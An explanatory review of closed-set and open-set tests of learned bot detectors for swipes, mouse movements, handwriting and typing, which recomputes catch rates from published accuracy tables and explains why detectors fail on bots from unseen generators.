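# Do bot detectors trained on one synthetic generator catch bots from another? Closed-set and open-set tests of learned detectors

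## What do closed-set and open-set tests of a bot detector measure?

A bot detector is a program that labels online activity as human or automated. The activity can be a swipe on a phone, a mouse movement between two clicks, a typed sentence, a browsing session or the whole history of a social media account. Websites use detectors to guard against account takeover, scraping and card fraud. Researchers use them to separate automated accounts from people in studies of elections and misinformation. Most current detectors are learned, which means an algorithm fits the rule that separates humans from bots to labelled examples of both.

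The human examples usually come from volunteers or public datasets. The bot examples often come from a generator, a program that the researchers wrote or trained themselves. A high score may then mean that the detector recognises bots, or only that it recognises the output of one generator. Two kinds of test separate these possibilities. A closed-set test uses new bot samples from a generator that also supplied training data, while an open-set test uses samples from one that did not.

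### What a detector takes in

Most detectors work on features, which are numbers computed from a recording, rather than the recording itself. *BeCAPTCHA* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2020) computes six features for each touchscreen swipe: the duration, the straight-line distance between the end points, the path length, the angle, the mean velocity, and the ratio of path length to distance. It also uses summary statistics of the phone's accelerometer. *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2020) splits the velocity curve of a mouse movement into overlapping pulses, following a theory of how muscles produce rapid movements, and describes each trajectory by 37 numbers taken from those pulses. Typing detectors use the times between pressing and releasing keys.

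A browsing session gives a detector more data to use. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) used 17 measures of behaviour (such as the rate of mouse events and the length of clicks) and seven yes-or-no facts about the browser. Social media detectors use profile data, posts, activity patterns and follower networks.

### Why researchers make their own bots

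Humans are easy to record, but real bots with trustworthy labels are much harder to get because bot operators have good reason to hide their accounts. Platforms remove automated accounts but keep their tools and data private, as Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. Outsiders therefore have to label accounts by eye or by rule of thumb, and there is evidence that human annotators are more likely to call an account a bot when they disagree with its opinions. Yang, Nieweglowski and Yaish (2026), in *FISSION*, describe the available labels as "scarce and aging" and warn that labels based on rules of thumb can reflect quirks of how the accounts were collected.

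Web traffic has the same problem. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) set aside well-known crawlers such as Googlebot, then labelled a traffic record as a bad bot if its application field contained the word "bot" and as benign otherwise. This rule labels a malicious bot as benign if that field lacks the word.

Researchers who produce the bot samples themselves know where each one came from. Some run real automation software. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) sent bots and AI agents to honeysites, which are websites built to record their visitors, and kept 1,383 visits of known origin. More often, researchers simulate the bots. Choudhary and colleagues, who also found real labelled bot traffic hard to obtain at scale, drew 5,000 bot samples from three invented profiles. A generator of this sort is little more than a table of averages and spreads. In their model,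 human clicks last 110 milliseconds on average, "scripted" bot clicks 50, and "sophisticated" bot clicks 85.

Other generators produce whole movements. The handcrafted one in *BeCAPTCHA* draws a straight swipe and spaces its points so that the finger seems to accelerate at the start, as human fingers do. Its counterpart is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One network turns random numbers into artificial swipes. The other, the discriminator, receives a mixture of artificial and human swipes and outputs a guess about which is which. Training alternates between them: it adjusts the discriminator to guess better, and the swipe-making network to produce swipes that the discriminator mistakes for human. After many rounds the researchers can use the swipe-making network alone as a source of bot samples. (In the GAN literature "generator"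 means this one network; in the wider sense used above it covers any method that produces bot samples, and for social media the botnet or software behind the accounts.)

Researchers can use synthetic bots as training data and to test detectors against harder attacks than their existing bot samples provide, as Acien and colleagues point out in their study of mouse movements.

### The classifiers

A few standard algorithms recur in this literature. A support vector machine (SVM) treats each sample as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and places the boundary between the human and bot points so that the gap on either side is as wide as possible. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new sample the majority label among the training samples most similar to it (*BeCAPTCHA* uses ten). A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which picks a label through a series of yes-or-no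 questions about the features, and outputs the label picked by the most trees.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward from earlier steps. It can take the raw trajectory without hand-picked features, but in the mouse study the recurrent networks needed at least 2,000 training samples to match the performance the other classifiers reached with 500.

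All of these detectors learn from examples of both classes, whereas a one-class detector learns only from human samples and flags whatever looks unlike them. In theory, it cannot overfit to a generator because it never trains on one. Researchers still use synthetic bots because training on them can make a detector much more accurate. With their fullest feature set, Acien and colleagues got 59.9% accuracy from a one-class SVM and 98.2% from an SVM trained on both human and synthetic trajectories. The comparison favors the second SVM, though, because this was a closed-set test, in which the test bots came from the same ten kinds of synthetic movement as the training bots.

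### The two tests and their names

A closed-set test uses new bot samples from the same generator, or collection of generators, that produced the detector's training samples. The score measures how well the detector has learned the boundary between humans and those bots. An open-set test uses bots made in some other way, so it measures whether that boundary also separates humans from bots of a different origin.

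*BeCAPTCHA-Type*, a keystroke study by DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues, uses the terms "closed set" and "open set" in this sense. Earlier papers from the same laboratory use other names. *BeCAPTCHA* calls the closed-set test "multiclass" and the open-set test "agnostic", while a preliminary *BeCAPTCHA* paper by Acien, Morales and colleagues (2020) calls the open-set test "cross-multiclass". "Multiclass" is confusing because there are only two classes, human and bot; the preliminary paper used it as the opposite of "one-class". Work on AI-generated images tends to use the terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution", as *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) does for detectors trained on pictures from two image models and tested on pictures from a third.

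Researchers with several generators can test every combination of training and test generator. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) describes a detector trained on abstracts written by one language model and tested on abstracts from all seven models in the study. Repeating this for each model fills a seven-by-seven table, called a transfer matrix, with training generators as rows and test generators as columns. The diagonal cells hold closed-set scores, and the rest hold open-set scores. The matrix need not be symmetric, since a detector trained on generator A may catch generator B's bots while one trained on B misses A's.

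A low score off the diagonal does not by itself identify the cause. *GIFTBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating forged regions in images, includes a four-by-four matrix of manipulation sources and cautions that the sources also differ in ways that were not matched. Two bot generators may likewise differ in speed, path shape and timing at once.

Training on a single generator is a harsh condition, because a real developer would use every generator available. Leave-one-generator-out testing is closer to that situation. It trains the detector on all generators but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each generator. *When Are Predictions Enough?* (2026), a study of deepfakes, uses this method with eight generators and illustrates three problems. Some real images appeared in the data of more than one generator, so the researchers removed the matching rows from the training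 data. Any two rounds share six of their seven training generators, so the eight results are not independent, and a simple calculation can underestimate the uncertainty. The system also builds on frozen, pretrained models that may already have been trained on output from the "unseen" generator, a problem the researchers could not remove.

### A different task with almost the same name

Open-set recognition differs from an open-set test of a bot detector. The term goes back to a 2013 article by Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They considered a classifier trained on some classes, say dogs, birds and frogs, that is then given a raccoon. An ordinary SVM assigns every point in the feature space to one side of its boundary, however far that point lies from the training data, so it may well label the raccoon a dog. Scheirer and colleagues required that the classifier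 be able to label an input "unknown". *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) likewise defines the task as classifying the seen classes accurately and also dealing with the unseen ones.

Applied to generators, this becomes a question of attribution. *Face-trace* (Infantino, Schiavella and Amerini, 2026) describes a system that works only on synthetic faces, so it does not test whether a face is synthetic. It either identifies the known generator that made a face or rejects the face as the product of an unknown one.

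So the right answer to the same sample differs. Given a swipe from a generator absent from training, a bot detector should output "bot", while an open-set recogniser should output "unknown". Scheirer and colleagues even proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (test classes + target classes))

A bot detector has two classes in training and the same two in testing, and both are targets, so the formula gives 1 − √(4 ÷ 4), or zero. An open-set test of a bot detector therefore counts as a completely closed problem, because it introduces a new kind of bot but no new class. One-class detectors are closer to open-set recognition, since they treat "human" as the only known class and reject everything else. Even specialists confuse these terms. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025), another work on synthetic faces, opens its problem definition by saying that closed-set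 attribution and open-set rejection are "often conflated in the literature".

### Catch rate, false alarms and accuracy

A detector normally gives each sample a score and flags the sample as a bot if the score passes a threshold. The catch rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of bot samples it flags. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of human samples it flags.

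Accuracy, the share of all samples labeled correctly, mixes the two in proportions that depend on how many of the samples are bots. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* excluded good crawlers from its traffic data, which left 148,610 benign records and 50,212 bad bots. A detector that labeled every record benign would be 75% accurate on this data but catch no bots.

Many of the behavioural studies avoid this by testing on equal numbers of humans and bots. Suppose there are n of each, and write C for the catch rate and F for the false alarm rate. The detector labels n(1 − F) humans and nC bots correctly, out of 2n samples, so

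accuracy = ½(1 − F) + ½C

Now give the same detector, with the same threshold and the same human test samples, bots from a different generator. Nothing has changed on the human side, so F stays where it was. Only C can move, and it carries half the weight:

fall in accuracy = ½ × fall in catch rate

A 20-point drop in accuracy therefore means that the share of bots the detector catches falls by 40 points. This holds along a row of a transfer matrix, where one detector is tested on several generators, but not down a column, where different detectors are tested on the same bots and may have different false alarm rates. On unbalanced data, the same formula works for balanced accuracy, the average of 1 − F and C.

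In balanced tests, one of DeAlcala and colleagues' random forests had an accuracy of 1.00 in the closed-set condition, so its false alarm rate, F, was close to zero. Its accuracy against typing from another generator was 0.51. Rearranging the formula gives the share of bots caught, C = 2 × 0.51 − 1 + F, or about 0.02. The detector therefore caught roughly 2% of the bots (between 1% and 4%, allowing for rounding in the published figures) and classified the rest as human.

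Detectors that behave very differently can all score 50% accuracy on a test set split evenly between bots and humans. A detector that guesses at random catches about half the bots and flags about half the humans. A detector that flags everybody catches every bot but also turns away every human. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show a website how many bots a detector would catch or how many humans it would turn away.

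### Measures that do not fix a threshold

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen bot sample gets a higher bot score than a randomly chosen human sample. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high when the catch rate drops sharply. For example, if all humans score below 0.1, bots from a new generator score between 0.2 and 0.4, and the threshold chosen with the old bots is 0.5, then the AUC is 1 but the catch rate is zero.

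The equal error rate has a similar limitation. It is the error at the threshold where the share of missed bots equals the false alarm rate, so an equal error rate of 10% corresponds to 90% accuracy on a balanced test. Finding that threshold takes labelled bots from the test generator, which a defender facing a new kind of bot does not have. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* uses a stricter test, choosing its threshold on validation data and keeping it fixed for the unseen generator. It reports the catch rate and false alarm rate at that threshold alongside the AUC.

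## What happens when touch and mouse detectors meet movements from another generator?

In 2020, Acien and colleagues tested phone-swipe detectors against two bot generators. Their best touch detector classified at least 97% of samples correctly when the test bots came from the generator used in training. When the bots came from the other generator, it got about half right, no better than guessing. Using data from the phone's accelerometer made the drop smaller. Later studies of mouse movements, handwriting and AI phone agents use newer and more varied generators but rarely leave one out of training, so the 2020 swipe experiment is still some of the most direct evidence on detectors of this kind.

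### The swipes and the two generators

The human swipes come from HuMIdb, a dataset of phone use that the same laboratory collected through an Android app. Six hundred volunteers installed the app on their own phones and completed eight short tasks, such as typing a sentence or drawing digits with a finger, in up to five sessions at least a day apart. Nobody supervised them, so they could be sitting, standing or walking. They moved between tasks by dragging a "Next" button to the right, and the detectors had to classify these swipes.

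For each swipe, a detector received the six touch features and, in some tests, the mean, median, root mean square and standard deviation of the accelerometer signal along each of the three axes. Acien and colleagues left out finger pressure because most phones do not report it.

The handcrafted generator makes straight swipes, sampling their lengths and angles from distributions fitted to the human data. Its accelerometer readings are random numbers with the same average and spread as real ones. The GAN was trained on more than 10,000 human samples and produces both the finger's path and the accelerometer signal. Both generators copy the average and spread of human swipe durations, so duration alone does little to help a detector tell synthetic swipes from human ones.

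### The first results

The preliminary paper tested only an SVM. With touch features alone, its equal error rate in closed-set tests was 2.2% for handcrafted swipes and 4.1% for GAN swipes. Adding accelerometer data cut these rates to 0% and 0.8%. Acien and colleagues then used both touch and accelerometer data to test the SVM on swipes from the generator it had not been trained on. The equal error rate was 10.1% when they trained it on handcrafted swipes and tested it on GAN swipes, and 7.2% for the reverse. They concluded that the system still classified around 90% of samples correctly.

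A website could not count on reaching that 90%, because it would have no labelled samples of the new bots to set the threshold. The preliminary paper also has no open-set test with touch features alone, which turned out to be the harder case.

### The later results

The later paper added a nearest-neighbour classifier and a random forest, trained each classifier on 1,000 samples (half of them human), and reported accuracy on balanced test sets. Each figure is an average over five random splits, and accuracy varied by about 0.1 points between splits.

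| Features | Classifier | Closed-set, handcrafted | Closed-set, GAN | Open-set, "handcrafted" column | Open-set, "GAN" column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | SVM | 94.2% | 95.5% | 51.7% | 56.6% |
| Touch | Nearest neighbour | 80.6% | 94.6% | 53.8% | 63.6% |
| Touch | Random forest | 99.9% | 97.3% | 52.2% | 50.1% |
| Touch + accelerometer | SVM | 99.2% | 99.8% | 82.4% | 68.8% |
| Touch + accelerometer | Nearest neighbour | 99.0% | 99.7% | 86.0% | 60.1% |
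| Touch + accelerometer | Random forest | 99.9% | 99.6% | 85.8% | 54.4% |

With touch features alone, the random forest was the best classifier in both closed-set tests but performed close to chance in both open-set tests. The nearest-neighbour classifier was the worst in the closed-set tests and the best in the open-set tests, though its highest open-set accuracy was only 63.6%.

The accelerometer helped much more in one open-set column than in the other. In their conclusion, Acien and colleagues report an open-set accuracy of 80–90% with accelerometer data. That range fits the handcrafted column, where the three classifiers score between 82.4% and 86.0%, but all three score below 70% in the GAN column. Their discussion also mentions detection rates above 90%, but no open-set accuracy in the table is that high.

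All the human swipes came from one dataset, and the researchers split the samples at random, so the same person's swipes could appear in both training and testing. The open-set tests changed only the bots. Testing on new users with new phones might have lowered the scores further.

### Which generator was the test generator?

The open-set figures are hard to interpret because the paper does not specify whether each column refers to the training generator or the test generator. The recall figures listed beside the accuracies suggest an answer. Testing a detector on new bots does not change its false alarm rate, so a detector that labels 92% of humans correctly in a closed-set test should also label about 92% correctly in an open-set test.

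In the closed-set tests with touch features, the nearest-neighbour classifier has a recall of 74.7% in the handcrafted column and 92.0% in the GAN column. In the open-set tests these values roughly swap, to 91.9% and 74.5%. The same happens with the SVM (89.4% and 95.0% become 96.6% and 88.5%) and the random forest (99.9% and 94.7% become 93.9% and 99.9%). The swap makes sense if "recall" is the share of humans labelled correctly and the open-set columns name the test generator. In the preliminary paper, the columns name the training generator instead. According to its caption, the 10.1% in the handcrafted column comes from training on handcrafted swipes.

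On this reading, each detector's catch rate, the share of bots it caught, is twice its accuracy on a balanced test minus the share of humans it labelled correctly. For the random forest with touch features, tested on handcrafted swipes, this gives 2 × 52.2 − 93.9, or about 10%. The other catch rates are calculated the same way and are also approximate.

| Features | Classifier | Trained on GAN, tested on handcrafted | Trained on handcrafted, tested on GAN |
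|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | SVM | 7% | 25% |
| Touch | Nearest neighbour | 16% | 53% |
| Touch | Random forest | 10% | under 1% |
| Touch + accelerometer | SVM | 65% | 39% |
| Touch + accelerometer | Nearest neighbour | 72% | 22% |
| Touch + accelerometer | Random forest | 72% | 9% |

The random forests' accuracy was near 50% because they labelled almost all humans and bots as human, not because they guessed at random. Only one touch detector, the nearest-neighbour classifier trained on handcrafted swipes, caught more than half of the unfamiliar bots, but it also flagged about a quarter of the humans.

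With accelerometer data, all three classifiers transferred better from GAN swipes to handcrafted ones than the other way round. The preliminary paper's error rates show the same pattern, but with a much smaller gap (7.2% against 10.1%). Part of the difference between the papers must come from the measure, because the equal error rate allows a new threshold and accuracy does not. The SVMs may also have been trained on different amounts of data.

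The random forest with accelerometer data shows how much the threshold can matter. Tested on GAN swipes, it has an accuracy of 54.4% and an AUC of 99.2%. If both figures are right, the detector gave nearly all the GAN swipes higher bot scores than nearly all the human ones, but most of the GAN swipes still scored below its threshold. At the threshold where the detector misclassifies an equal share e of bots and humans, every misclassified bot scores lower than every misclassified human, so at least e² of all human–bot pairs are in the wrong order. An AUC of 99.2% means only 0.8% of pairs are in the wrong order, so e is at most √0.008, or about 9%. That threshold would therefore have given an accuracy of about 91% or more.

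The AUC may be a misprint, however. The other two classifiers have AUCs of 88.6% and 81.2% in the same test, and the table contains other figures that cannot be right. Precision is the share of samples given a label that really belong to that class. On a balanced test, it cannot be below 50% if accuracy is above 50%, yet four of the six open-set results with touch features have this combination. The large drop in accuracy appears for every classifier, so it doesn't depend on any single cell, but the exact catch rates are less reliable.

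### Perfectly straight swipes

Acien and colleagues compared the distribution of each touch feature across humans and the two generators. They found that the ratio of path length to distance, which they call movement efficiency, is always exactly 1 for handcrafted swipes because these are straight lines. Human swipes in this task are roughly straight too, but the finger wobbles a little. The researchers say this difference is why classifiers trained on handcrafted swipes recognise them so easily.

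Movement efficiency is a shortcut feature here because it separates the training classes through a quirk of one generator. This probably also explains why the random forest scored 99.9% on handcrafted swipes and the nearest-neighbour classifier only 80.6%. A decision tree can separate nearly all the bots by testing only whether the ratio is greater than 1. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares swipes on all six features, so a tiny difference in one of them has little effect.

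The shortcut fails on GAN swipes because they are curved. The GAN's paths are smoother than people's, without abrupt changes of direction, and the researchers compare their shape to a parabola. They are also long relative to the distance between their endpoints. The GAN's swipes therefore seem to bend more than human swipes, while the other generator's are too straight. A rule learned from either generator could easily classify the other's swipes as human.

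### More training data made transfer worse

The researchers also varied the number of training samples from 70 to 1,400. As the number grew, closed-set accuracy rose, mostly before 1,000 samples, but open-set accuracy fell, which surprised them. They suggested that with more samples the classifier learns to detect one particular generator, and called this "some kind of overfitting to the specific bot generation method".

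This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of a small sample and more data usually helps. A generator's regularities are real and become clearer in a larger sample. They also appear in new samples from the same generator, so learning them improves a detector's closed-set results. The evidence is thin, though. Each curve shows the best performer in its test, which was the random forest in the closed-set test and the nearest-neighbour classifier in the open-set test, so the two curves do not follow the same detector. With only two generators, it is also hard to know how general the effect is.

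### Mouse movements

The same laboratory's mouse study used more kinds of bot. It combined 5,000 movements from 58 people clicking on a series of buttons with 10,000 synthetic movements. A GAN generated half of the synthetic movements, and simple functions generated the other half in nine kinds, one for each combination of three path shapes and three speed profiles. Acien and colleagues trained a separate random forest to distinguish human movements from each of the nine kinds and from the GAN's movements. With the fullest feature set, all ten detectors had accuracies between 98.0% and 99.9%. A single random forest trained on everything reached 98.7%.

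When the researchers used only the features based on muscle movement and looked at one pair of buttons at a time, accuracy fell as low as 88.0% for a curved path that sped up and then slowed down, as human movements do. It never fell below 96.7% for the GAN. They had expected the GAN's movements to be harder to detect, since its paths looked very human when plotted. A movement that looks realistic to a person can still be easy for a classifier to detect, perhaps because GANs leave patterns of their own in the data.

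These are all closed-set results, though the GAN's largest discriminator also reached 89.9% accuracy on function-based paths, which it had not trained on. High scores against ten kinds of bot are better evidence than high scores against one, but the swipe detectors scored just as high in closed-set tests before they failed.

A detector can also lose accuracy when it must cover several generators at once, even if it was trained on all of them. With touch features alone, the SVM's accuracy in the swipe experiment fell from about 95% on each generator separately to 85.8% on the two together. *DMTG* (2024), which introduced a newer generator of mouse paths, compared separate detectors with one unified detector. With the unified detector, accuracy fell from around 90% to around 80% on the new generator's paths, from about 92% to 90% on paths from Ghost, a rival generator, and from 99% to 95% on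 average for the other models. The largest drop was on the paths that were already the hardest to detect. This suggests that it is difficult to fit one boundary to several kinds of bot when some of them move much like people, though it is not an open-set result.

*How Effective Is Mouse Dynamics Against Web Bots?* (2026) varies how sophisticated the attack is, using data from two purpose-built websites. Its attacks include replays, in which a bot plays back movements recorded from a person. A random forest caught every synthetic attack and most cross-domain replays, which use recordings from a different interface. The tasks on the two interfaces differed in complexity, so the replayed movements did not fit. Detectors trained without labelled bots struggled with these cross-domain replays. Detecting recordings replayed in their original setting required a method that compares each new movement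 with earlier ones.

Replays are hard to detect from movement because the movement is human. A detector can only catch them through something else, such as a mismatch with the page or a close match with an old recording. Perfect detection of synthetic paths is therefore little evidence that a detector can catch replays.

### Handwriting

*Telling Human and Machine Handwriting Apart* (Leiva, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of synthetic movement, and it counts signatures, finger gestures and mouse pointing as handwriting. It used seven synthesizers to imitate the human samples in ten public datasets. These included the GAN from the mouse study, a diffusion model and two methods based on a theory of muscle control. A small recurrent network trained to distinguish the imitations from the originals had an average AUC of 98.3% and an average equal error rate of 1.4%. It did almost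 as well when trained on a tenth of the data.

These scores came from raw trajectories, which record the change in position and time from each point to the next. When the network received only the speed of the pen, its scores were lower, with an AUC of 65% in the worst case. Leiva and colleagues argue that position and time together are harder to fake than speed alone. Raw trajectories may also have helped because many human recordings have uneven time intervals between points, while several synthesizers produce points at a constant rate. The network could use this difference without learning anything about how hands move. It did something similar with the simplest synthesizer, whose movements were the easiest to detect because their timestamps did not fit their positions.

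The study also includes an "out-of-domain" test, in which the network was trained on one dataset and tested on samples from all the others. The paper reports that it generalised reasonably well. The best training set was the most varied one, with 72 different symbols drawn on 94 different smartphones. However, the test held out datasets but apparently not synthesizers, so the people, devices and symbols were new to the network but the kinds of forgery were not. The swipe experiment changed the generator but kept the same human dataset. Neither experiment shows what happens when both change, as they would on a real website.

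### AI agents on phones

By 2026, researchers could record swipes from AI agents that operate phones instead of inventing all their bots. In *Turing Test on Screen*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded people and several such agents in 21 apps. The unmodified agents swiped in straight lines, much like the handcrafted generator of 2020. In social media apps, a swipe's largest deviation from a straight line was enough on its own to separate agents from people with 99.7% accuracy. Checking for straight swipes, a shortcut that had seemed specific to one artificial generator, would therefore have caught some real agents six years later.

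After Zhu and colleagues altered the agents' swipe paths to look more human, the accuracy of the same feature fell to between 55% and 76%, depending on the alteration. They used the best threshold for each version of the swipes, so a detector with a threshold set on the unmodified agents could do no better and might do much worse.

Scores fell less for classifiers that used all 24 features of a swipe. An SVM went from 98.2% to between 87.5% and 96.3%, and XGBoost, which builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting earlier errors, went from 100% to between 94.5% and 98.2%. Changing the shape of a path leaves other signs of a bot unchanged, such as where the finger lands. The agents also paused between actions while their models computed the next one, typically for 5 to 10 seconds with one agent and 50 to 80 seconds with another.

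Accelerometer data may now help detectors less than it did in 2020. Neither of the old generators produced convincing motion data, so a detector trained on one could catch the other by the same weakness. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *ActReal* that 71.1% of their artificial phone actions passed as human even when detectors used touch and motion data together.

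## Does a detector of synthetic typing recognise typing from another synthesizer?

Transfer can work much better for typing than it did for swipes, but the result depends heavily on the classifier. In 2023, DeAlcala and colleagues trained typing detectors on bots from one synthesizer (the field's usual word for a generator) and tested them on bots from another. With enough training data, an LSTM had an accuracy of at least 0.99 in both directions. A random forest that did about as well in the closed-set tests fell to 0.94 in one direction and 0.51 in the other.

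### The typing data

The human samples come from Dhakal and colleagues, who recorded 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 people. Each person memorised 15 sentences of at least three words and at most 70 characters, and typed them as fast as possible on their own keyboard.

DeAlcala and colleagues describe each keystroke by four intervals. The hold latency runs from pressing a key to releasing it, and the inter-key latency from releasing it to pressing the next one. The press latency is the time between two successive presses, and the release latency the time between two successive releases. These last two add no new information, because they follow from the others:

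press latency = hold latency + inter-key latency

release latency = inter-key latency + hold latency of the next key

Monaco (2016) likewise points out in *Robust Keystroke Biometric Anomaly Detection* that two kinds of interval are enough to calculate the rest. The inter-key latency can be negative, since people often press the next key before releasing the last. Someone who holds a key for 100 milliseconds and presses the next one 20 milliseconds before releasing it has an inter-key latency of −20 milliseconds and a press latency of 80 milliseconds.

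Some of the detectors also received a code for each key. The bots typed the same texts as the humans, so the detectors could not tell them apart by the choice of keys alone.

### Three ways to imitate typing

The "universal" synthesizer pools the timings of 100,000 typists. For each type of interval, it estimates one probability density by placing a small bell curve on every recorded value and adding the curves. To make a bot sample, it draws a random hold latency and a random inter-key latency for each key, then adds them up to get the press and release times. Each draw is independent of the key and of earlier draws.

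The "user-dependent" synthesizer does the same for one person at a time, so its bots type at that person's speed. It has only 15 sentences per person to learn from.

The third synthesizer is a neural network that takes a key and outputs the parameters of a distribution for its timing, such as the mean and spread of a bell curve. The synthesizer then draws a random value from that distribution. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded human timings as probable as possible under these distributions. This gives each key its own typical timing, but the network is still trained on all the typists together, because one person's sentences are too few to train it.

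The researchers trained their detectors on 20, 100 or 500 typists. Each typist contributed 15 human sequences and 15 synthetic ones, so the smallest training set had 300 of each and the largest 7,500. They cut every sequence to 30 keys and discarded shorter ones. They tested every detector on the same 15,000 sequences, half of them synthetic, based on people who were not in the training data.

### Closed-set and open-set accuracy

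The open-set test used only the universal and neural synthesizers. DeAlcala and colleagues considered this the fair comparison because neither synthesizer models individual users. The table gives accuracies without key codes, by number of typists in the training set.

| Classifier | Trained on | Closed-set, 20 | Closed-set, 100 | Closed-set, 500 | Open-set, 20 | Open-set, 100 | Open-set, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
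| Random forest | Universal | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | Neural | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| SVM | Universal | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| SVM | Neural | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| LSTM | Universal | 0.53 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| LSTM | Neural | 0.53 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Naive Bayes | Universal | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
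| Naive Bayes | Neural | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

How well the random forest and the SVM transfer depends strongly on which synthesizer they were trained on. With 500 typists, the SVM trained on neural bots lost two points of accuracy on universal ones, which means its catch rate fell by about four points. The SVM trained on universal bots caught only about 18% of the neural ones, and the random forest about 2%. Adding key codes raised the forest's accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.54 and the SVM's from 0.59 to 0.62.

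DeAlcala and colleagues conclude that the neural bots are harder to detect. The closed-set scores don't show this, because both kinds are almost perfectly detectable with 500 typists. One possible explanation is that the neural bots lie between the humans and the universal bots on whatever measure these classifiers use. A boundary drawn tightly enough around the humans to exclude neural bots would then exclude universal bots too, but one drawn to exclude universal bots could leave neural bots on the human side.

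Adding typists to the training data raised the closed-set accuracy of the random forest trained on universal bots from 0.94 to 1.00, but lowered its open-set accuracy from 0.84 to 0.51. The gap in catch rate between the two tests grew from about 20 points to 60 and then 98. There were signs of this effect in the swipe experiment, but the evidence here is firmer because both trends come from the same type of classifier, while the two swipe curves followed different ones. When the training and test synthesizers were swapped, more data raised the forest's open-set accuracy from 0.88 to 0.94. Extra data seems to do harm only when the classifier learns features from it that are specific to one synthesizer.

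The LSTM behaves differently. With 20 typists, it performs near chance in both tests, so it has learned almost nothing that could transfer. Its performance in both tests is mediocre with 100 typists and nearly perfect with 500, when the choice of training synthesizer makes almost no difference.

DeAlcala and colleagues also ran two older detectors on the same data, with key codes and 500 typists. One measures the distance between human and bot features and had an accuracy of 0.49 in each direction. The other, an SVM from 2012, had an accuracy of 0.62 when trained on universal bots and 0.98 when trained on neural ones, close to the results of their own SVM.

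### A flaw that both synthesizers may share

The LSTM must have learned something that separates humans from both kinds of bot. The researchers do not identify it, but it may be the dependence between timings in real typing. Both synthesizers draw each interval independently of the others, so their output lacks this dependence, and a network that processes the whole sequence could learn to detect its absence. This explanation is an inference from the design and the scores, and the experiment did not test it.

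The naive Bayes scores support the same conclusion. This classifier estimates how typical each interval is of humans and of bots, then combines the estimates as if the intervals were unrelated. DeAlcala and colleagues attribute its low accuracy to this assumption. The classifier scored between 0.63 and 0.65 in every open-set test and no higher than 0.70 in any closed-set test, however much data it had. Scores above 0.5 mean that some single intervals differ between humans and bots, but evidently not by much.

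Typing speed is probably the most important source of dependence between the gaps separating keystrokes. *TypeNet* (2020), a study of how to identify people by their typing, reports an average rate of 5.1 keys per second with a spread of 2.1, so speed varies widely between people. Each person's gaps are mostly long or mostly short, depending on their speed. A synthesizer that pools everyone's gaps can put a fast typist's gap right after a slow typist's.

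A simple model shows how visible this could be. Suppose that typists' average gaps differ with variance B, and that each person's gaps vary independently around their own average with variance W. A single gap from a random typist then has variance B + W, and a synthesizer that copies the pooled distribution reproduces this correctly. But the average of 30 gaps has a different variance in the two cases:

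human sequence: B + W/30

pooled synthetic sequence: (B + W)/30

If B and W are equal, the first is 15.5 times the second. Some human sequences are fast throughout and others slow, while the bot sequences all have roughly the same average speed and vary erratically within each sequence. A classifier that judges one gap at a time can't detect this difference. The neural synthesizer adds differences between keys, but it mixes typists in the same way.

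Other studies help narrow down which dependence matters. Antal and Buza (2023), in *SapiPin*, report that Dhakal and colleagues found huge differences between slow and fast typists in inter-key times but very similar key-press times. In their own recordings of 111 people typing PINs on phones, they found almost no correlation (−0.04) between a person's average hold time and average gap. If the same is true of keyboards, the dependence that matters is between one gap and another, not between holds and gaps. Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, measured a correlation of just 0.087 between successive intervals in human typing, so neighbouring gaps may be only loosely linked once a person's overall speed is set aside.

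Independent draws could also produce sequences that make no physical sense. If a synthesizer draws a hold of 60 milliseconds and an inter-key latency of −90 milliseconds, the press latency is −30 milliseconds, so the next key goes down before the current one. Recordings normally list keys in the order of pressing, so human data should contain few or no such cases. This can't be the whole explanation, because a random forest could also learn to flag negative press latencies with simple thresholds. If they were equally common in both synthesizers' output, the random forest should have transferred as well as the LSTM did.

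The closed-set results for the user-dependent synthesizer fit the idea that speed matters. This synthesizer also draws each timing independently, but it takes all of a bot's timings from one person. Its bots were the hardest to detect. With 500 typists and no key codes, the random forest reached 0.94 and the SVM and LSTM 0.93, compared with 0.99 or 1.00 for the pooled synthesizers. With key codes, the LSTM rose to 0.99, presumably because the bots' timings don't depend on which key is pressed.

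Training an LSTM on universal bots and testing it on user-dependent ones would test the explanation much better, because user-dependent bots lack the most obvious flaw. DeAlcala and colleagues did not test this combination, so their open-set test excluded the bots that were hardest to detect in the closed-set test.

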